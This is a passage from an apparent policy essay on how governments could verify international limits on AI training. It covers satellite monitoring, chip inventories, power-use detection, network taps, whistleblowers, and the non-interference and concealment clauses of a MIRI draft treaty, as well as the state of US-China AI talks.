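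Four studies from 2024 and 2025 asked how governments could verify an AI agreement, and all of them considered methods other than satellites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compiled an early list of ten methods from published work and informal interviews with experts. They class remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers as national technical means because these five need little or no help from the suspected state. This is broader than the term's use in the nuclear treaties, which left out human sources. The other five methods depend on inspections or special chip features. Wasil and colleagues consider the national technical means a good starting point for finding large sites, but weaker when an operator spreads compute over several smaller ones.

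Scher and Thiergart, who reviewed the literature and consulted experts, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. They assume that the cheater is a government with large resources. Most of the methods they examined would need years of research, but they argue that inspectors with enough access could often substitute for the missing technology.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews. They consider rules on groups of thousands of chips working for months, and describe six largely independent layers of verification:

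- security features inside the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each of the six layers, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues mention satellite images only as a less robust supplement to these layers.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which training could spread over small data centers at little cost, algorithms would improve quickly, and even secret military uses of AI might need checking. Under these assumptions, it concludes that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. The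 paper finds unilateral methods of limited use for verifying rules on computation, because one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations.

The studies agree, but they are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage is an author of both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher of both the Scher and Harack reports. All four are judgments about what could work, and none tests a complete system against someone trying to cheat. Their shared point about satellites is still convincing because it follows from what a camera can record.

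### Counting chips from the factory onward

A declared inventory would work much like the data exchange under New START. Each state would list its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start at once if they had access to the buildings.

New chips are easier to follow than existing ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could therefore record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today. A complete inventory would still depend on states declaring the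 millions of chips they already have, so the search for hidden sites matters most when an agreement begins.

A chip could also reveal its approximate location by replying to signals from servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to prevent this.

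With an inventory of a site's chips, inspectors can compare the computing the site could have done with the permitted work they can confirm. For example, a hypothetical declared site with 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm that permitted work used 6.9 million. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours are only 4 percent of the total, but at full speed they would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is twice the lowest proposed ceiling and a fifth of a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a lower ceiling requires much more complete accounts.

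### Checking what the chips are doing

Chip-use verification means finding out what kind of work the chips are doing without learning the secrets in that work. The least intrusive method is to measure how much electricity the chips use. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Power use is less regular when chips run inference for many separate users.

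In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that programs had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, using power, network traffic and other measurements from inside the computer system. It warned that power alone could not distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published the false alarm rate. By October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had shown that a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden within work the operator had declared as inference. The result covers synchronous training, in which the chips work in step.

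More recent work looks at finer signals, such as the electric current that feeds the chips. The data in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include recordings of an Nvidia H200 running training, inference and non-AI workloads.

An accuracy of 95 percent would still be too low to justify an accusation. If inspectors tested 1,000 declared sites, 10 of which were secretly training, and the test was right 95 percent of the time for both honest and cheating sites, it would flag 9 or 10 of the cheating sites and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. About five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could still use the test to decide where to look more closely. However, the 95 percent figure comes from ordinary workloads whose operators had no reason to disguise them, while a cheating operator would try to make training look like something else.

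Examining the work itself gives stronger evidence but threatens more secrets. Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes a system with four steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data traveling to and from the servers.
2. The taps reduce each record to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal what it contains. The foreign verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
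3. Later, the verifier picks some of the records at random. The owner has to put them into a sealed computer system, which checks that they match the hashes.
4. The sealed system reruns the work and gives the verifier only the answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the work was permitted.

As with New START's inspections, a small random sample can be enough. If one record in 1,000 came from forbidden work and the verifier opened 3,000, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the forbidden records. Sampling covers only work that passes through the taps, so Cankaya requires guards or cameras at the site, continuous checks on the cables, and occasional inspections of the equipment.

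The design would ease one of the problems that American officials had with Soviet telemetry, because a verifier that asks for random records does not reveal what it suspects or how it found out. It does not solve the problem of ambiguous evidence. A hash could fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one digit. Cankaya says that the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, and asks specialists in verifying nuclear and other weapons agreements for advice.

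None of this is ready for use. Cankaya wants a system that could be installed in existing data centers within weeks or months and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, but calls the plan a draft for others to criticize. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which also proposes taps on a data center's traffic, offers a schematic design. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years, but as of 2026 these proposals are still at the design stage.

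A simpler approach would prevent forbidden work instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange data with the outside fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to read any code. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments might need about a year to impose comparable restrictions.

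### Inspectors and insiders

Human sources need the least new technology. Inspectors could count chips, examine cables and visit a suspicious building on short notice. But the inspected government would worry about what else they might learn, as the Soviet government did about its missile bases. A data center holds customers' data and the files that make up the AI models, which a visitor might steal. Harack and colleagues suggest moving the sensitive checks to a special data center that both sides have examined and trust, where computers could run the tests and release only the results. No such facility exists, and building one would itself require a good deal of cooperation.

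Employees may know about violations that no sensor would detect. Wasil and colleagues point to an American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for helping expose misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid a $415 million settlement. A government could set up a similar program for AI without waiting for new hardware, and could pair it with regular interviews of data center staff.

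Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most ready of the six layers, but do not know how well the methods would work against a determined state. That depends on how many people the violation needs and how loyal they are. A large secret site needs builders, engineers and guards, any of whom might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a smaller site employs fewer people, so human reports are weakest for the sites that satellites are most likely to miss.

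## Whether the same promises could protect monitoring of AI compute

Satellites can find the largest AI data centers partly because few owners try to hide them and nobody blinds the satellites. A government that meant to break an agreed limit on AI would have reason to hide its data centers and blind the satellites. An AI agreement could therefore include the 1972 promises against interference and deliberate concealment, and at least one draft does.

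### A draft that copies the 1972 wording

The draft comes from MIRI, whose researchers want governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until someone knows how to do so safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. A conference version by Scher and colleagues (2026) followed in July 2026. In both versions, they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

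Article X copies the three paragraphs of 1972 almost word for word, and its notes cite the ABM Treaty. The drafters made two important changes. They left out the sentence that exempted current practices, and they defined NTM, which the American-Soviet treaties never did. The definition, in Article II, includes "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities".

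| | 1972 agreements | START I | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of NTM | None | None | A broad list that includes computer intrusion |
| Does the hiding have to be deliberate? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the parties may still cover | Current practices | Missiles at ICBM bases; weapons under weather shelters | No listed exceptions |
| On-site inspections | None | Yes | Up to 20 a year in each country on suspicion, besides routine monitoring |

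The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. To enforce this, it would allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. It defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if fast links connected them or they worked on the same task.

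Sixteen H100s running continuously would need one to two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the number format, so a forbidden run outside a monitored facility would be very slow. The same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in four to seven days. For runs of that size, the draft depends largely on owners to report themselves.

A party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision, and until then officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. But the draft's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15 that decides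 by majority, so an accused state could not block an inspection alone. That text describes its writers as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

Similar clauses are hard to find elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight proposals, six of which use satellites. None of these measures is a promise not to interfere with the satellites or hide from them, but the comparison covers technical methods and leaves out legal questions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the agreements of the 1970s relied on national technical means, but its own plan for an international AI agency turns to inspections, limited to the largest clusters to protect trade secrets.

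### Satellites and computer intrusion

The promise not to interfere with satellites would work almost unchanged for monitoring AI compute. The satellites that photograph missile silos also photograph the cooling towers of data centers, and a state could jam or dazzle them in the same ways. If the United States and China made this promise, it would be the first of its kind in force between them.

The draft would make it easier to show that a satellite is checking compliance. In 1984 American officials had trouble showing that the satellites the Soviet Union had jammed were collecting evidence about a treaty limit. The AI limits would apply to chips in any building in the country, so almost any satellite that photographs buildings could be checking compliance. But a military would find the promise harder to accept, because it would protect reconnaissance of nearly everything.

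The definition includes aircraft, but they gain less protection from it. The draft protects only lawful monitoring, so it would not cover uninvited flights over foreign territory.

The word "cyber" causes more trouble, because ordinary network defense could lead to a complaint under either promise. Suppose Chinese intelligence officers plant software in an American AI company's network that reports how many chips are running. A security engineer who finds and deletes the software has destroyed a Chinese monitoring instrument, which looks like interference. Repairing the flaw that let the software in could look like concealment.

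The condition of lawful use also applies to intrusion, which gives the drafters a partial answer. But the law on intrusion is disputed. If it forbids every intrusion, the word "cyber" protects almost nothing. If it allows some, the engineer would have to know which intrusions are lawful before deleting anything.

The engineer also cannot tell who planted the software or what it is for. A program that counts chips might also copy a model or switch off the cooling, whereas a camera in orbit cannot damage what it photographs. The Chinese government could not claim protection for the program without admitting that it planted it.

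Washington is unlikely to accept a clause that tolerates intrusion for verification, because it would give hackers with ties to the Chinese state a legal excuse. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes such hackers as still embedded in critical American infrastructure after the leaders met in May 2026. In December 2025, the administration had paused plans to impose sanctions over the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which may have exposed nearly every American's phone data.

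The simplest fix is to limit NTM to instruments that work from outside the other state's territory and networks, and to add that each party may secure its own computers. The CTBT similarly reserves each party's right to protect sensitive sites. Governments would presumably continue to spy by computer, as they always have with human agents, but the target could defend itself without breaking the agreement.

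Remote location checks, in which foreign servers time a chip's replies, fall between the two categories. A firewall that slows all foreign traffic would distort the timing even if nobody meant to cheat. These checks depend on the owner's cooperation, so a separate duty to keep them working would be more suitable than a ban on interference.

### What would count as hiding a data center

The draft has no exemption for the roofs that data centers already have. An ordinary roof is lawful under the narrow reading of "deliberate" that SALT II adopted, but under the wide reading almost every data center would be in breach on the day the agreement took effect. The drafters presumably intend the narrow reading, so accusers would have to prove a motive, as in the 1970s.

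Bringing back the current-practices exemption would allow too much concealment. In 1972 it mainly covered shipyards and silos, where practices changed slowly. For AI it would cover the Chinese practice of putting substations inside buildings, the Amazon buildings with no obvious outdoor cooling, and secret contracts between owners and users. It would also be hard to apply, because builders keep changing how they power and cool their sites and could call each new design current practice.

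An observer learns nothing from a roof, because every honest owner has one. A ban on hiding cooling equipment would be more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters, and that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out. In the invented example of 1,000 states, 100 of which were cheating, suppose that 2 percent of the honest states and half of the cheats hid the cooling at a large site. Then 50 of the 68 states with hidden cooling, or 74 percent, would be cheating.

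Several visible steps could count as hiding under such a rule:

- enclosing or disguising the cooling units, generators or substation of a large site
- covering a site during construction, when the equipment is easiest to identify
- sending waste heat into a river or the sea so that no cooling units are necessary
- building the data center underground or under water

Some owners would have innocent reasons for these steps, such as reducing noise or saving energy. Drawing on the START treaties, the parties could drop the word "deliberate", forbid the listed steps above a certain size, and agree on exceptions that the owner has to declare. A declared exception could trigger an inspection, much as inspectors looked under the covers that START I allowed.

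Underground and underwater sites deserve their own rule. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could use undersea data centers for secret training with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, especially if combined with supply-chain checks, but a completed site would be much harder to find. Repairs would be far easier in a mine or excavated cavern with its own power supply than under water, and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining. If the agreement prohibited large data centers in such places, an accuser who found one would not have to prove why it was built there.

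None of these rules would help with small sites, because a violator would not need to hide them from satellites. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 16 H100-equivalents draw about 16 kilowatts, and the smallest site that satellites find reliably draws 625 times as much.

The old promises are much better suited to higher limits. Two other proposals in the comparison also restrict the speed of a group of chips. They would require a license starting at 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations a second (at most about 1,000 H100s) and forbid groups above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰. A group running at 10²⁰ would need between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, and satellites could hardly miss a site that size unless its owner took unusual steps to hide it.

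For smaller sites, the MIRI draft relies on chip tracking, challenge inspections and informants. Baker and colleagues add that companies supplying specialized data center parts could reveal undeclared sites, and that checks of declared buildings could look for hidden rooms. The MIRI draft also goes beyond the nuclear treaties by protecting human sources. Under Article X, any mistreatment of a whistleblower violates the treaty, and the parties must offer whistleblowers asylum.

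### Encrypted computing and the missile tapes

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Article VII draws on START I's exchange of missile telemetry. The article requires each monitored facility to let verifiers confirm that its chips are not being used for forbidden work, and to shut down if the verifiers cannot confirm this.

Like a missile test, a training run produces a stream of data that shows an expert what the machine is doing. But a test missile has to broadcast its data over long distances, so a foreign receiver can pick them up. AI chips exchange data through cables inside a building, and operators normally encrypt what they send outside to protect themselves and their customers.

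SALT II's rule would therefore work badly. The rule allowed encryption unless the encryption impeded verification, and almost any encryption of computing traffic would impede it to some degree, since the content would help show whether the chips were training. A government that complained would also be asked which data it could not read, a question the American side refused to answer about the SS-25 missile. Answering it about a data center would reveal even more, because it would imply that the government had access to the traffic inside.

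START I avoided the argument by requiring each side to hand over nearly everything its missiles broadcast during test flights. A tape from a test flight shows a rival how a missile performs without handing over the missile. Applying the same rule literally to AI training would be dangerous, because a complete record of a training run would contain the model itself.

The draft tries to limit this risk. Developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, but the inspectors could study them only on site and could not take away storage devices. Two other provisions weaken these precautions. Article IV requires a party to give the agreement's technical body copies of the model, including the finished version, on request. Article X requires that body to pass any information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Together, these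 articles could send an American company's model to the Chinese government, or a Chinese model to the US government. Another paragraph requires officials to protect commercial secrets, and the text does not settle which duty prevails. Most of these models would be below the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling and use only approved techniques, which would limit the loss.

A better precedent is START I's acceleration profile, a single series of readings that testers always had to supply. An AI site could report its power use, the number of chips at work and the volume of data moving between them at fixed intervals, while the data themselves stayed encrypted. The agreement would also have to ban cables that bypass the meters, much as START I restricted data capsules. Random checks like those Cankaya proposes could then test whether the reports were true. The reports would have to continue by default, unlike New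 START's exchange, which stopped when Russia refused to meet.

### Stolen models, private owners and sabotage

Developers worry most about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. This is a strong objection to monitoring by inspectors, network taps or computer intrusion, all of which could expose the weights. It does not apply to satellites, so a government could promise not to interfere with them without risking the theft of a model.

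Companies own most large AI data centers, unlike the missiles of the Cold War, which belonged to governments. Article IV of the draft accounts for this by requiring each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from conducting forbidden training. The concealment ban in Article X mentions only the parties, so a company that disguised a site on its own initiative might not put its government in breach. Adding the same phrase to Article X would extend the ban to companies, and governments would then need domestic laws telling builders what they may cover. Daley's hypothetical US-Chinese agreement similarly assumes national laws that require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering.

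Many data centers are also in third countries. An American company, for example, may own chips housed in a Gulf state. Only the host government can stop someone from jamming a satellite or roofing over a substation there, so the host has to make the promises. Daley accepts that a real agreement would depend on such states. The MIRI draft encourages its parties to help detect dangerous activity in countries that stay outside the agreement, but those countries would have made no promises. A rule like SALT II's ban on circumvention through other states would apply if a party moved its own chips abroad to escape monitoring.

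Evidence collected to verify an agreement could also help someone attack a data center. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centers will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Article XII of the draft allows parties, as a last resort, to carry out cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence, so an accused government could reasonably ask whether the other side's photographs were for verification or for choosing targets.

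An agreement protecting satellite monitoring would add little danger, because the locations of the largest sites are already public and the satellites will pass overhead with or without it. Data centers also differ from mobile missiles, which need secrecy to survive and strike back. A country that lost a data center would lose money and computing power, but its nuclear deterrent would probably be intact. This argument will weaken if armed forces come to depend on a few large AI sites.

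Inspectors pose a greater risk because they learn where the power feeds and cables run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, so that a visit to one reveals less about the other. They rate this as highly feasible and estimate that it would take one to two years. The MIRI draft would also gather chips into relatively few facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in this, since an operator could cut the power to all of a facility's chips at a single point, but a saboteur could do the same.

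### Disputes that take longer than a training run

The Standing Consultative Commission took from January to April 1975 to deal with the first American complaint about concealment. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ ceiling in about 14 hours at full speed. The draft gives an accused state five days to answer an inquiry, enough time for the same site to perform almost nine times the permitted computation.

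No commission could settle a dispute before such a run was over. But the 1972 promises mainly protect observation of things that take a long time to build. A large data center takes many months to complete, and its substation and cooling units appear before its chips start running. A dispute about a covered substation can wait a few weeks, as the dispute about the net over the Soviet test silo did. Stopping a run in progress would need something faster, such as on-site meters that trigger a shutdown.

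Better algorithms are a more lasting threat to the promises. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to stay equally strict. The smallest site that satellites can recognize would not shrink at the same rate, so a growing share of the dangerous computing would take place at sites too small for them to recognize.

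The drafters respond by restricting research into more efficient training methods, including training spread over many sites. The head of the technical body could also change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless Washington and Beijing both agreed to keep it. Lowering the thresholds faster would not help anyone find the smaller groups of chips, however. A secret research team is much harder to photograph than a data center, yet the promises would keep their value only if the research restrictions worked.

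### A promise that comes before any limit

Article X protects the monitoring of compliance with "the provisions of this Agreement", but no government has yet accepted an international limit on AI training. If the United States and China signed only those paragraphs of Article X, the paragraphs would protect nothing because there would be no limit to monitor. A stand-alone promise would have to specify what monitoring it protects, for example the observation of data centers above 100 megawatts.

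Some proposals begin with transparency and leave limits for later. Under the path MIRI suggests, each country first tracks its own AI chips and shares limited information. The two countries then disclose the hardware behind their most important AI systems, notify each other of major training runs, and negotiate limits afterwards.

Daley considers a bargain in which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. It would not require a cap, so both sides could continue their work with less risk of surprise. He thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival.

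Experience with the nuclear treaties supports part of this idea. When American officials complained about Soviet covers in 1975, they had years of earlier photographs to compare them with. An observer who starts watching only when a limit takes effect cannot tell whether a cover is new. Protecting satellites early would let both sides record what data centers look like before there are limits to evade. The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices is also encouraging, because it set no limit on weapons and was still working after Russia and the United States had stopped exchanging New START data.

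The main argument against a stand-alone promise is that in 1972 each government let the other watch in return for a limit on the other's missiles. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the reward for compliance is avoiding an arms race, which a promise without a limit would not prevent. Such a promise is likely to last only if it requires little of each government. Leaving satellites alone in peacetime requires little, since both countries already tolerate them. A concealment ban would require more, because owners would have to expose designs that they prefer to keep from competitors, and without a limit to verify, it would be hard to say what concealment was impeding. The case for an early promise is therefore fairly good for non-interference and weak for a concealment ban.

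### Where the American-Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but none of the reported outcomes concerns verification. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. A previous meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on September 24 that the new dialogue had just held its first session.

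Trump was receiving Xi in Washington on the same day. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and says he added that China took the same position. The summit still produced a channel for AI incidents and a plan for another AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments could use such a channel to raise questions about a suspicious site, as was done through the Standing Consultative Commission, but they have not agreed on any rule that a site could violate.

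The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. According to Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. That agreement would be extremely hard to verify with NTM, since satellites cannot show whether a person or a program gave an order.

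Many specialists think the talks should stay modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for an exchange of technical practices and oppose turning that exchange into an arms-control-style deal. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) concludes that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and suggests that each country reduce the risks on its own, in parallel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing favors narrow technical exchanges and has called a sweeping framework "unrealistic", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

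*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, an obstacle that better verification would not remove. Salib therefore thinks Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. In 1972, by contrast, the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, so it could accept a freeze without conceding inferiority.

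Others want to prepare for verification before it is politically possible. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use the dialogue with China to do this. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear verification to propose an exchange between experts, and urges them to begin the technical work even if an agreement seems unlikely.

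Some of that work has started outside government. On November 24, 2026, Chinese and Western scholars published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). It examines how to turn broad aims into claims that the other side can check, through oversight, mathematical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. Some of these methods are more mature than others, and the scholars expect that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.
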